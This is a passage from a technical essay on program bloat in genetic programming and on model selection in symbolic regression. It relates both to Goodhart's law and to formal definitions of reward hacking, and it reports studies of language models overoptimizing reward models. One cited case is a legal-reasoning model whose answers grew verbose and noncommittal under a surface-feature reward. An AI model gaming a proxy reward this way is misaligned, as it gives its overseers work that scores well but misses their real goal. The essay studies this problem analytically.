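The covariance, Cov(s, f), is positive if larger programs tend to have higher fitness. The formula makes two assumptions:

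- Selection is fitness-proportional, so a program with twice the fitness is twice as likely to become a parent.
- Crossover leaves the mean size unchanged on average, as it does when it treats both parents alike.

Under fitness-proportional selection, a program with size sᵢ and fitness fᵢ has a chance fᵢ / Σf of becoming a parent, so the expected size of a parent is Σ(sᵢfᵢ) / Σf. By the definition of covariance, this equals mean(s) + Cov(s, f) / mean(f). Crossover doesn't change the average size, so the children have the same expected size as the parents.

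Take four programs:

| Size | Fitness | Chance of becoming a parent | Product of deviations from the two means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2/12 | (−7.5) × (−1) = 7.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 3/12 | (−2.5) × 0 = 0 |
| 15 | 3 | 3/12 | 2.5 × 0 = 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 4/12 | 7.5 × 1 = 7.5 |

The mean size is 12.5 and the mean fitness is 3. The covariance is the average of the last column, 3.75, so the mean size is expected to grow by 3.75 / 3 = 1.25 nodes, to 13.75, in the next generation.

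Under these assumptions, the equation shows that the population grows on average only if size and fitness have a positive covariance, meaning that larger programs tend to have higher fitness. It doesn't explain why they would, so each explanation of growth has to account for the covariance. With protection, small parents have more damaged children, which are themselves small and score badly. With removal bias, children that lose a large, useful branch become both smaller and worse. The number of long programs doesn't produce the covariance by itself. A complexity penalty can slow growth by lowering the covariance.

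For other selection methods, one can replace fitness with the expected number of times each program is chosen. Very little selection is needed for programs to grow. Suppose 499 programs in a population of 500 have perfect scores, and one damaged program is half the average size. Tournaments of seven will almost never choose the damaged program, so the expected average size rises by about 0.1%. At that rate, the trees would double in size in roughly 700 generations.

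Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) observed growth of this kind in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*. Near the end of one run with 500 programs, an average of only 0.38 programs per generation had less than the best fitness, yet the average program size doubled in just under three thousand generations. By the equation, damaged programs about a third smaller than average would be enough to produce this growth, although chance may also have contributed.

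### When fitness stops mattering

If a search ignores fitness, every program has the same chance of becoming a parent. The covariance between size and that chance is zero, so the expected growth is also zero. Banzhaf and Bakurov cite a 1994 study by Tackett that found that growth was proportional to the strength of selection and that bloat didn't occur when selection ignored fitness.

Average size can change even when expected growth is zero. In Langdon's runs without selection, it rose and fell at random. Eventually a population may consist only of tiny trees, and the sizes then stay small because crossover between tiny trees can't produce large ones. Langdon compares this to a gambler who keeps making fair bets and has to stop after losing everything.

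The same thing can happen in a search that still rewards fitness, once the trees are large enough. If a tree has s nodes, c of which form a useful core, a random cut lands in the core with probability c/s. In a population of M trees, crossover should cut a core about Mc/s times per generation. This number falls below one when s exceeds Mc. Many generations then contain no damaged programs, so selection has nothing to act on and the trees are as likely to shrink as to grow. For 500 programs with an average core of 497 nodes, the limit would be about 248,500 nodes.

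Langdon offered this limit as speculation and tested it with ten runs of 50 programs for up to 100,000 generations. The predicted limit was about 25,000 nodes and the median of the average tree size was 42,507, so the prediction was about right for a typical generation. It did not predict the extremes well, since the largest trees in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes. By the end of the runs, the average size had fallen to between 0.01% and 6% of the maximum. Only two of the ten runs solved the problem, so most of this evidence comes from populations that had settled on a worse program.

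The limit is harder to reach when scores can improve by tiny amounts. Langdon and Banzhaf evolved formulas to match the polynomial x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points, scoring them by average absolute error. Some runs lasted a million generations, and the largest trees had almost 400 million nodes. In the ten runs with 4,000 programs, tree size grew roughly as the number of generations raised to a power between 1.1 and 1.9, and every run hit a cap of 15 million nodes. Fitness also kept improving, often in more than a thousand small steps. Some of the growth may therefore have come with better fits, but the target needs only a few dozen nodes.

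Even here, programs didn't always grow. In one run with 48 programs, more than 90% of the trees ended up with five nodes, and the trees stayed small for a million generations. Crossover could copy this formula reliably, so larger versions had little advantage. Two other runs found similar small formulas, but after thousands of generations crossover produced bloated versions that took over. None of the runs with 48 programs solved the problem, so the stable formula was not a good answer.

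### How much of an evolved program does anything?

In Langdon's typical multiplexer run, a program from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 could affect its output. A program from generation 500 had 16,831, of which 141 could. The useful code was around the root of the program tree and changed little over thousands of generations, while the inert code around it varied greatly in size.

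Shorter runs on ordinary data produce formulas with less removable material. Banzhaf and Bakurov evolved populations of 100 formulas for 100 generations, with no limit on size, and measured how much of each formula they could remove. Their program finds branches that give the same outputs on the training data and replaces the larger with the smaller, such as replacing x + x + x with 3x. This shrank the formulas by a factor of two to three on average without changing their predictions on the training data, apart from rare rounding errors.

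Also merging branches with slightly different outputs made the formulas 10 to 20 times smaller, but it made the best formulas worse, so the reduction isn't a good measure of useless code. In one example, the rougher simplifications left a single node. The exact simplification gives a better estimate. The formulas it produced still grew during the runs, but much more slowly than the originals.

A branch that doesn't affect a program's output on the training data can still affect it on new data. Aldeia describes work by Helmuth and colleagues (2017) in which programs that had failed on new cases often succeeded after simplification. The likely reason is that some of the code had no effect during training, and so didn't change the reward, but gave wrong results on new inputs.

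Other parts are redundant but hard to remove. *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026) finds that evolved formulas can contain removable structure even where the data determine the parameters well. It also finds that setting parameters to zero isn't always enough to remove a part that the data determine poorly. In AutoREC's circuits, for example, removing a parallel branch with a million-ohm resistor requires letting the resistance go to infinity, since setting it to zero could turn the branch into a short circuit.

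Researchers also disagree about whether a search should remove inert code while it is still running. *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025) cites a count in which only about 40% of the expressions a search visited were unique, so much of the work went into repeats. It also notes that redundant numerical parameters make it harder to find good values for the rest. However, it cites Ebner's opposing argument that having many versions of a formula gives the search more routes to a good one. Aldeia describes more recent work by Banzhaf and colleagues (2024), who argue that neutral changes can decide whether a search succeeds, because they let it move among equivalent programs until it reaches one that is a small change away from an improvement.

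Banzhaf and Bakurov point out that inert code can also block improvement, because if most changes have no effect, few of them can help. But progress can slow without stopping, as it did in the long polynomial runs. In one of them, crossover found a better formula in generation 752,071, in a tree with 13,196,331 nodes.

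## Is this an instance of Goodhart's law?

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply the law to almost any target, usually in the simpler form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Fit seems to become a less reliable measure of a formula's quality when a search optimizes for it. If a scientist writes down a short formula and it matches the data closely, the match is good evidence for the formula. But a search that optimizes for fit can find a polynomial that matches the data perfectly and predicts new data badly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law.

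Redundant parts are harder to classify. The polynomial gained terms because they raised its score, but 2x + x − x scores the same as 2x.

### Selecting for luck

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a case where the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapses under optimization. They describe four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

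The regressional mechanism operates whenever the proxy equals the goal plus noise. Picking the highest score then selects for luck as well as merit. If ten formulas are equally good and noise adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, the winner's score will overstate its merit by about 1.5 on average.

Some people would not call this Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height. The tallest person probably isn't the best player, but if taller people are better on average, height remains as good a guide among the very tall as it was before. On this view, regressional Goodhart is just the error to expect from an imperfect measure.

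Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out when such an error does real harm. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. If G and ξ are normally distributed around zero and G varies more than ξ, the average goal among candidates scoring above a high threshold m is about

m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2Cov(G, ξ)).

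If the discrepancy is independent of the goal, and the goal has a variance of 4 and the discrepancy a variance of 1, this is 0.8m. Raising the threshold therefore keeps improving the goal, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining candidates shrinks to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign.

Fitting noise is worse, because luck and merit are not independent. Suppose the noise has a known width, and each formula contains the true law plus some useless coefficients and makes predictions that are a weighted sum of fixed terms. The useless coefficients then raise the expected χ² on new readings at the same positions by as much as they lower χ² on the old readings, so among such formulas a closer fit means worse predictions. The ninth-degree polynomial's predictions are the old readings, so it repeats their errors. It lowers χ² from the true law's 8.8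 to zero, but on ten new readings it would score 18.8 on average, against 10 for the true law.

A real search also finds useful terms, so selecting for fit may help at first and do harm later, as it did with the polynomials fitted to sin(1 + x²).

*Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends Bayes' rule as a simple remedy for the regressional case. In the example with independent luck, that means multiplying every score by 0.8. This corrects the winner's inflated score but doesn't change which candidate wins. The correction changes the ranking only if expected luck differs between candidates. In a model search it does, because each useless parameter adds to the expected luck. The discount therefore has to grow with the number of parameters, which makes it a complexity penalty.

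Recent experiments with language models support the view that optimization is selection with noisy scores. Developers often train these models with a reward model, which learns from comparisons between responses to predict which ones people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that the true reward rises and then stalls or falls as optimization against such a proxy continues. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how this depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. They used a large reward model as the source of true rewards and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then generated up to 8,192 responses to each test prompt and chose the one the small model scored highest.

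The best achievable true reward grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, trained on noiseless comparisons, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while a curve proportional to √M explained 80.3%. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the true reward in a simplified model, where the useful amount of optimization grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. These experiments selected text rather than formulas, so they don't show how many formulas a scientist should try, but they suggest that extra search soon needs much more data to be worthwhile.

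### Extreme scores, broken causes and opponents

Extremal failure occurs when optimization moves outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. On ten readings, the true law has a χ² of about ten on average. Well above ten, a lower χ² usually indicates a better formula. Well below ten, it mostly indicates fitted noise, as with the ninth-degree polynomial, which fits every reading exactly and has a χ² of zero. Manheim and Garrabrant give a machine-learning example in which the formula is too simple rather than too complex. Someone uses a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed range, and optimization then moves to a region where those terms matter.

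In causal failure, an intervention raises the proxy but bypasses whatever used to connect it to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. Fit to the data can fail as a proxy in a similar way. A scientist who can adjust only a few terms usually has to find something close to the right law to match the data closely, but a search that can add terms freely doesn't. In practice, this failure is hard to tell apart from the regressional case.

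Adversarial failure requires an agent that exploits the proxy to pursue its own goals. Crossover in genetic programming has no goals, and AutoREC's agent only learns which edits lead to reward, so adversarial failure seems irrelevant to both.

None of the four mechanisms describes 2x + x − x well, because its fit is as informative about its predictions as the fit of 2x is. In Langdon's multiplexer run, all 500 programs eventually had perfect scores, so the score could no longer correlate with size or anything else. The score still accurately measured performance on the multiplexer, although one could call the loss of correlation a collapse.

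### When a reward omits something that matters

A different account of Goodhart's law starts from what the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who cares about L attributes of the world but gives an agent a proxy that mentions only some of them. The model has four main ingredients:

- A state s = (s₁, …, s_L) lists the amount of each attribute. Attribute i cannot fall below a minimum bᵢ.
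- The designer's utility U(s) is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also increases with every attribute. This represents limited resources.
- The proxy is continuous, depends on J < L of the attributes, and increases with each of them. The agent pushes it as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if an agent settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum in that state. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some resources, which the agent could use to raise an attribute the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the agent could not have settled.

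This result may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem identifies when it isn't. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here roughly means that moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any such incomplete proxy and any u, there is a minimum for an omitted attribute low enough that optimizing the proxy leaves the designer with utility no higher than u. Without compactness, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this result doesn't hold.

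The proof of the first direction uses the same trade. Compactness ensures that, among the feasible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. If the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough, the agent can reduce that attribute further and raise the proxy above this score. Any state with a proxy score above this maximum must have utility below u.

Suppose the attributes are fit and simplicity, measured as minus the number of nodes, and the designer's utility is fit minus a fixed penalty per node. The compactness condition holds when fit is measured by mean squared error, because error can't go below zero and enough nodes will push utility below any level. The minimum is also low enough if the search has no tight cap on size.

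But the condition on resources, that every loss of simplicity must allow a better fit, often fails. With noisy data, it roughly holds as a search adds free coefficients, until there are as many coefficients as readings and more can't improve the fit. With noiseless data, adding parts can't improve the fit once the formula is right. The theorem therefore helps explain the ninth-degree polynomial, but not a multiplexer program with a million nodes.

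Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an efficient agent, which reduces an attribute only if doing so improves the proxy. An efficient search would still fit noise, but it would never add x − x. They prove that small changes by an efficient agent improve true utility if the proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most, relative to the resources they use. This suggests that a search can safely reward only fit at first, while errors are large. Its designer would need to change the reward once the remaining errors matter less than size.

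Wang and Huang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* by modeling an agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which are evaluated. The agent gives the unevaluated dimensions less weight than the designer would, so it never puts more effort into them than the designer would choose, and usually puts in less.

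That result applies to simplicity only if simplicity takes effort. A search that starts from tiny formulas produces simple models without effort at first, but later, removing a useless part may use up a proposal that could have improved the fit. Simplicity also takes effort in AutoREC, where deleting an idle branch takes an extra action and the episode may end before that happens.

### Can a proxy be safe from hacking and still allow bloat?

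Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether improving a proxy could ever make the true reward worse in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They studied policies, which are rules for choosing actions, but their definition works equally well for models. Two rewards are hackable if there are two candidates such that one reward is strictly higher for the first and the other is strictly higher for the second.

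In this example, the proxy reward is fit alone, measured as minus the mean squared error. The true reward is the proxy minus 0.01 for each node in the formula. On the ten measurements used earlier, four formulas score as follows.

| Formula | Nodes | Proxy: fit alone | True reward: fit minus 0.01 per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.04 (a constant) | 1 | −34.67 | −34.68 |
| 2x | 3 | −0.430 | −0.460 |
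| 2x + x − x | 7 | −0.430 | −0.500 |
| 2x + 0.001x² | 9 | −0.422 | −0.512 |

The model 2x + 0.001x² scores higher than 2x under the proxy but lower under the true reward, so this pair of rewards is hackable. The reversal occurs for any complexity penalty above about 0.0014 per node.

Without the last formula, the proxy ranks the constant last and gives the other two formulas equal scores. It never ranks a worse formula strictly above a better one, so the pair of rewards is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues call such a proxy a simplification, because it only turns some of the true reward's distinctions into ties. But a search using this proxy can still return 2x + x − x.

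The same thing can happen in a real search. A multiplexer score is the number of correct answers. Suppose the designer's true objective is this score minus a millionth of a point per node, and no program tree can have more than a million nodes. A difference in size can then never outweigh a correct answer, so the score is an unhackable proxy. Programs could still grow to the limit, because the score doesn't favor the smaller of two programs with equally many correct answers.

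Inert parts can contribute to a reversal if another change to the formula improves its fit. For example, 2.014x + x − x fits better than 2x, but its true reward is lower, at −0.493. Comparing average results can also turn a tie into a reversal. Suppose one search always returns 2x + x − x, and another returns 2x in 999 runs out of 1,000 and the constant in the remaining run. The first has the better average fit, −0.430 against −0.464, but the second has the better average true reward, −0.494 against −0.500. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all policies that choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or at least one of them is constant.

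Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider that standard too restrictive. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under some ordinary base policy, and they define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy's. To apply this to the table, suppose formulas at the start of the search are typically about as good as the constant. Returning 2x + x − x is a large improvement, so it isn't reward hacking in this sense. But at 0.01 per node, a version of 2x with more than about 3,400 nodes is worse than the constant, so a search that accumulates enough inert code can meet this definition even if its predictions are good.

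### Parts the reward favors and parts it ignores

Goodhart's law fits best when the reward directly encourages the excess. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained for legal reasoning with a reward based on surface features of its answers. After training, the answers were more verbose, contained more citations and jargon, and avoided firm conclusions. Training raised the proxy score, as it was designed to, but did not improve correctness, because the reward measured the wrong things.

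By contrast, adding a part that leaves predictions unchanged does not affect a fit score. Whether such parts accumulate depends on the search. Lissovoi and Oliveto's simple search accepts ties, so it can replace 2x with 2x + x − x. With the same reward, it would never make that replacement if it accepted only strictly better copies. The stricter rule would also block neutral changes that might lead to an improvement.

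One can reply that omitting size from the reward is enough to make this an instance of Goodhart's law. Even a tiny size penalty would rank 2x above 2x + x − x, so the omission is part of the cause. Rewarding fit can also favor size indirectly, because inert code makes changes less likely to damage working code.

This reply is convincing if Goodhart's law means that optimizing an incomplete measure can produce something its designer doesn't want. It is less convincing under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, which requires a relationship between proxy and goal to collapse. The broader definition also gives little help in choosing a remedy. With a penalty of 0.0001 per node, 2x scores higher than 2x + x − x, but 2x + 0.001x² still scores about 0.008 higher than 2x. To remove the incentive to fit noise, the penalty must be larger than the gain from a lucky fit. For inert parts, a designer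 can break ties in favor of smaller models, simplify the models, or change how the search edits them.

A reward that penalizes size can still penalize it by the wrong amount. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues, who divide proxy errors into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. A misweighted reward covers the right concerns but gives them the wrong importance, as when a complexity penalty is too weak. A reward with an ontological error uses the wrong quantity to represent a concern, such as node count when the designer wants readability. A reward with a scope error measures the right thing over too narrow a range, such as fit only where the scientist took readings.

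The idle branches that Jaberi and colleagues found in AutoREC's circuits may not come from any of these errors. If deleting a branch would have raised the final reward, then the reward ranked the circuits correctly, and the agent failed to find the better one.

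## How much must the fit improve to justify one more part?

By Wilks's result, adding a useless parameter raises twice the log-likelihood by 1 on average. A penalty equal to that average would be too weak, because the gain varies by chance and would exceed the penalty in about a third of data sets, so the useless parameter would be kept. Statisticians have derived several larger penalties, which differ mainly in what the chosen model is meant to do.

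In the formulas below, L̂ is a model's highest likelihood over all values of its p free parameters, N is the number of data points, and log is the natural logarithm.

### Predicting well and finding the truth

In 1974, the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a criterion for choosing the model that should predict new data best. The Akaike information criterion is

AIC = −2 log L̂ + 2p,

and lower values are better. An extra parameter must raise twice the log-likelihood by more than 2. If the noise has a known width, that means lowering χ² by more than 2.

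The 2 in AIC corrects for using the same data to set the parameters and measure the fit. Fitting a useless coefficient lowers χ² on the old readings by 1 on average and raises it on new ones by the same amount. The old readings therefore make the fit look better than it is by 2 per parameter, and AIC adds this back. Zhang, Yang and Ding (2023) derive the same correction more generally in *Information criteria for model selection*, for large samples and a model that contains the true law.

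AIC can choose the wrong model even when its estimates are right on average. It accepts an extra parameter if twice the log-likelihood rises by more than 2, and adding one useless parameter produces a rise that large in 16% of data sets. More data don't reduce this share.

Gideon Schwarz's criterion of 1978 instead looks for the model that most probably produced the data. The Bayesian information criterion is

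BIC = −2 log L̂ + p log N.

The log N reflects how precisely the data determine a parameter. Before the data arrive, the parameter could lie anywhere in some range. N data points typically narrow the plausible values to a fraction of that range proportional to 1/√N. This lowers the model's log-probability by ½ log N for each parameter, or log N on the doubled scale.

BIC is stricter than AIC when there are eight or more data points. With 1,000 data points, BIC requires an added parameter to raise twice the log-likelihood by 6.9, which a useless parameter does in 0.9% of data sets. With a million, the required rise is 13.8, which a useless parameter reaches in 0.02% of data sets. If the true model is on a fixed list of candidates, the chance that BIC selects it approaches 1 as the data accumulate.

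Both penalties depend on conditions that evolved formulas often don't meet. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026) points out that the penalties' derivations require the data to determine every parameter, at least locally. When c is zero in the term c·sin(dx), the data cannot determine d. BIC's interpretation also makes the most sense when one of the candidate models is true.

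The aims of AIC and BIC conflict. With 1,000 data points, BIC omits a real but weak term about half the time if its coefficient is 2.6 times its standard error, because 2.6 squared is close to BIC's threshold of 6.9. Omitting the term adds about 6.9 to the expected χ² on new readings at the same positions, while estimating its coefficient would add only 1. With a million data points, the threshold rises to 13.8, so omitting a term at the threshold adds 13.8, while estimating it still adds only 1. BIC's worst-case loss, relative to including the term, therefore grows without limit as the number of data points increases. AIC's threshold stays at 2, which keeps this loss bounded.

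Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that under fairly general conditions, no method that is certain to find the true model eventually can also keep its worst-case prediction error within a fixed multiple of the best achievable.

Ding and colleagues proposed a weaker combination in 2018, called the bridge criterion. It finds the true model if that model is on the list, and otherwise eventually predicts about as well as the best candidate. Zhang and colleagues also reject the common advice to use AIC for prediction and BIC for explanation. When the true model is a candidate, BIC may predict much better. In a small pilot study of disease genes, AIC may be the better choice even though the aim is explanation, because researchers can discard false leads in a follow-up study but can't recover a gene that the pilot dropped.

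Testing on held-out data still requires choosing between the two aims. Leaving out one data point at a time selects roughly the same models as AIC. To behave like BIC, the test has to hold out nearly all the data.

### Bayesian evidence and unused parameter space

BIC approximates a fuller calculation, the Bayesian evidence. This is the probability a model gives the data, averaged over all the parameter values that seemed possible beforehand:

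Z = ∫ L(θ) π(θ) dθ,

where π(θ) is the prior, the probability assigned to each value before seeing the data. A model with a wide range of possible behaviors has a low average if most of them fit badly.

For one parameter, suppose the prior is uniform over a range of width W, and the likelihood is a bell curve with standard deviation s that lies well inside this range. Then

log Z = log L̂ − log(W / (s√(2π))).

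The last term is the penalty for unused parameter space. For the model y = ax and the ten measurements of y = 2x from earlier, s is 0.036. If the prior allows a to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the penalty is 4.7. The penalty follows from the prior and the data, so nobody has to choose it separately.

But someone has to choose the prior. Extending the prior's range to 100 raises the penalty to 7.0, even though the best value of a and its uncertainty stay the same. An unlimited range makes the penalty infinite. *Priors for Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2023) treats this as a serious problem for formula searches, since nobody knows sensible ranges for the constants in millions of formulas.

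They adopt the fractional Bayes factor, a method by the statistician Anthony O'Hagan that uses part of the information in the data to form the prior and the rest to compare models. If the fraction is b = 1/√N and the initial prior is uniform, the result is

log Z ≈ (1 − b) log L̂ − (p/4) log N.

The formula no longer contains the arbitrary range, but removing it has substantially changed the penalty. For large N, the penalty per parameter is about half of BIC's. The survey *Are you sure?* (2026) also shows that the result depends only on the likelihood, the number of parameters and the fraction, so it doesn't penalize constants that need fine tuning.

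The evidence can also fail to penalize redundant components. In 2x + a − a, every value of a gives the same predictions, so averaging over a leaves the evidence unchanged. AIC and BIC would penalize a, but they would not penalize the extra terms in 2x + x − x, which has no free parameters. A search over structures therefore needs a penalty on the structure itself.

### The cost of writing a formula down

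The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, provides such a charge. Suppose a sender wants to transmit a table of measurements to someone who already knows the x values. The sender can transmit a formula and then the deviations from it. The total length is

L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the information needed to state the hypothesis, here a formula, and L(D|H) is the information needed to state the data once the receiver has the formula. The best model has the smallest total. A close fit shortens the second part, but a complicated formula lengthens the first.

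Length here is in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits. An efficient code uses −log q nats for an outcome with probability q, so L(D|H) is −log L̂, which puts fit in the same units as complexity.

Desmond represents the formula as a tree with k nodes and n distinct symbols. There are nᵏ ways to fill the nodes, so specifying one takes log(nᵏ) = k log n nats. Any whole number c that arises when simplifying the formula takes another log c nats.

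Constants such as 2.014 need more care, since stating all their digits would take forever. The sender rounds each constant θ to a multiple of some step Δ. A larger step saves digits but worsens the fit. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, find the best compromise as follows:

- The Fisher information I measures how sharply the fit worsens as the constant moves away from its best value. A rounding error d costs about Id²/2 nats.
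- Rounding errors spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, so d² averages Δ²/12 and the expected cost is IΔ²/24.
- Stating the constant takes log(|θ|/Δ) nats, plus log 2 for its sign.
- The sum of these costs is smallest when Δ = √(12/I).

For the slope in y = ax, I is 786 and the best step is 0.124. The fitted slope of 2.014 is about 16 steps from zero, so encoding it takes 2.8 nats, plus 0.7 for the sign. Collecting N times as much data multiplies I by N and adds ½ log N nats to the code length, as in BIC.

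The table shows all three scores on the ten measurements, omitting a constant that the formulas share. It lists 2x as x + x, which needs no numerical constant.

| Formula | Free parameters | χ² | AIC | BIC | Description length, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + x | 0 | 8.78 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| x + x + x − x | 0 | 8.78 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 12.1 |
| ax | 1 | 8.63 | 10.6 | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| x(a + bx) | 2 | 8.40 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 17.5 |
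| Ninth-degree polynomial | 10 | 0 | 20.0 | 23.0 | over 51 |

All three scores rank the true law first, even though the fitted slope had pushed it off the Pareto front. Only description length distinguishes x + x from the version with redundant terms. It also gives a reason to drop the square term, because the fitted b is 0.0085, about half of its best rounding step, and Bartlett and colleagues set any constant smaller than its step to zero.

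Description length also determines how much the fit must improve to justify a larger model. Desmond's main objection to choosing from a Pareto front is that the front doesn't determine this. Going from ax to x(a + bx) adds 6.4 nats for structure and at least 0.7 for the new constant, so χ² would have to fall by about 14 to justify the change, but it falls by only 0.23.

This exchange rate still depends on a choice of prior. Desmond shows that minimizing description length is effectively the same as choosing the most probable formula under a prior that favors shorter formulas. The totals therefore depend on the language used to write the formulas. To physicists, sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) looks more plausible than sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)), though k log n gives them the same length. Desmond and colleagues built an alternative prior that learns from existing equations which combinations of operators are common.

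The alternative prior greatly changed the result of a search for the energy function that drove the early universe's rapid expansion. The k log n prior favored exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which Desmond doubts would follow from a sensible physical theory. With the alternative prior, trained on published theories, the search selected θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) for one set of operators.

### Checking every formula up to a limit

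A good scoring rule doesn't help if the search never generates the best formula. Exhaustive symbolic regression avoids this by generating every formula allowed by a chosen set of operators, up to a maximum number of nodes. It removes duplicates, fits the constants and ranks the results by description length. For one set of eight symbols and up to ten nodes, Bartlett and colleagues obtained 5.2 million valid trees but only 134,234 distinct functions. The program fits each distinct function once but keeps its different written forms, because one may be shorter than another.

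On the bell-curve benchmark mentioned earlier, the exhaustive search's error dropped sharply at seven nodes, when it reached θ₁θ₀^(x²), with θ₀ = 0.6065 and θ₁ = 0.3989. These are close to 1/√e and 1/√(2π), the values for a standard normal distribution. Operon found a longer form of the same curve, but the other programs (PySR, DataModeler, FFX and QLattice) found only approximations that did not reveal the true formula. Desmond concludes that most symbolic regression programs fail even on very simple problems. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one benchmark, especially one whose answer lies within the exhaustive search's range, but noise can't explain the failures because the data had none.

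The method can search only small formulas. A typical run stops at ten nodes and takes about 200 hours of processor time. That time grows so quickly with formula size that even far more computing would add only about one node. A straight line already takes five nodes, and a standard formula for the density of dark matter around galaxies takes nine. Desmond expects a rewritten version to reach about thirteen. *Is Dark Energy Dynamical?* (2026) adds that the search is exhaustive only for the chosen operators and size limit.

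Using 32 measurements of how fast the universe expanded at different times, the search ranked a one-parameter formula above the standard cosmological equation by 7.12 nats, a probability ratio of about 1,240. Desmond doesn't take this as evidence against standard cosmology. The two formulas behave similarly over the range of the data, so the one-parameter formula ranks higher because it is shorter, and better data could reverse the order.

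In *The functional form of galaxy and halo luminosity and mass functions* (2026), Ford, Desmond and colleagues applied the method, again with a limit of ten nodes, to formulas for the number of galaxies at each brightness and mass. Many candidates had shorter descriptions than the formulas astronomers normally use. The score covers only the observed range, so the researchers also checked each formula's behavior beyond it before recommending any.

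### Searching raises the price

AIC and BIC were designed to compare a few models. When a search tries many terms and keeps whichever happens to improve the fit most, a penalty that suits a single proposed term is too small.

Suppose there are 1,000 data points and a search considers adding one of 100 useless terms, each with one parameter. Assume that their effects on the fit are independent. The chance of admitting a useless term works out as follows:

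1. By Wilks's result, the rise from a single term exceeds AIC's threshold of 2 with probability 0.157, and BIC's threshold of log 1000 = 6.91 with probability 0.0086.
2. The search adds a term if the best of the 100 exceeds the threshold. The chance that none does is (1 − 0.157)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00000004, for AIC and (1 − 0.0086)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.42, for BIC.
3. AIC therefore almost always admits a useless term, and BIC does so 58% of the time.
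4. Stating which of the 100 terms the model uses takes log 100 = 4.61 nats. AIC and BIC use twice the log-likelihood, so this adds 9.21 to the threshold, and BIC's becomes 16.12.
5. A single useless term exceeds 16.12 with probability 0.00006. The chance that at least one of 100 does is about 0.6%.

| Rule | One useless term | Best of 100 useless terms |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 16% | Almost 100% |
| BIC | 0.9% | 58% |
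| BIC plus log 100 nats | Not needed | 0.6% |

The extra penalty works because the probability that a chi-squared value exceeds a large x falls roughly as e^(−x/2). Adding 2 log 100 to the threshold reduces each term's chance of passing by luck by a factor of slightly more than 100, which offsets having 100 terms to choose from. Without the extra penalty, BIC's threshold would be this high only with ten million data points.

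Zhang and colleagues call the extra error from searching through many models the "searching price". The extended BIC, which Chen and Chen proposed in 2008 for data with many possible variables, includes a penalty for this kind of error. Its strictest setting gives exactly the threshold of 16.12 in this example.

Description length already accounts for the number of candidate models, because at most 2ᵏ models can have a description of k bits or fewer, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains. Picking out one of the 134,234 functions from the exhaustive search would take 11.8 nats if all their descriptions were equally long. The k log n rule gives 16.1 nats for a ten-node formula with five kinds of symbol. This is higher because the rule also counts invalid trees and duplicates.

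The example assumes that candidate terms are independent. In a real search they often overlap, as x² and x³ do over a short range, and the best of 100 overlapping terms gains less by luck. A term with an adjustable wavelength, such as sin(dx), however, acts like many candidates at once. The higher threshold also makes real but weak effects easier to miss, since a term's coefficient must now be about four standard errors from zero.

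### Which criterion picks the right formula?

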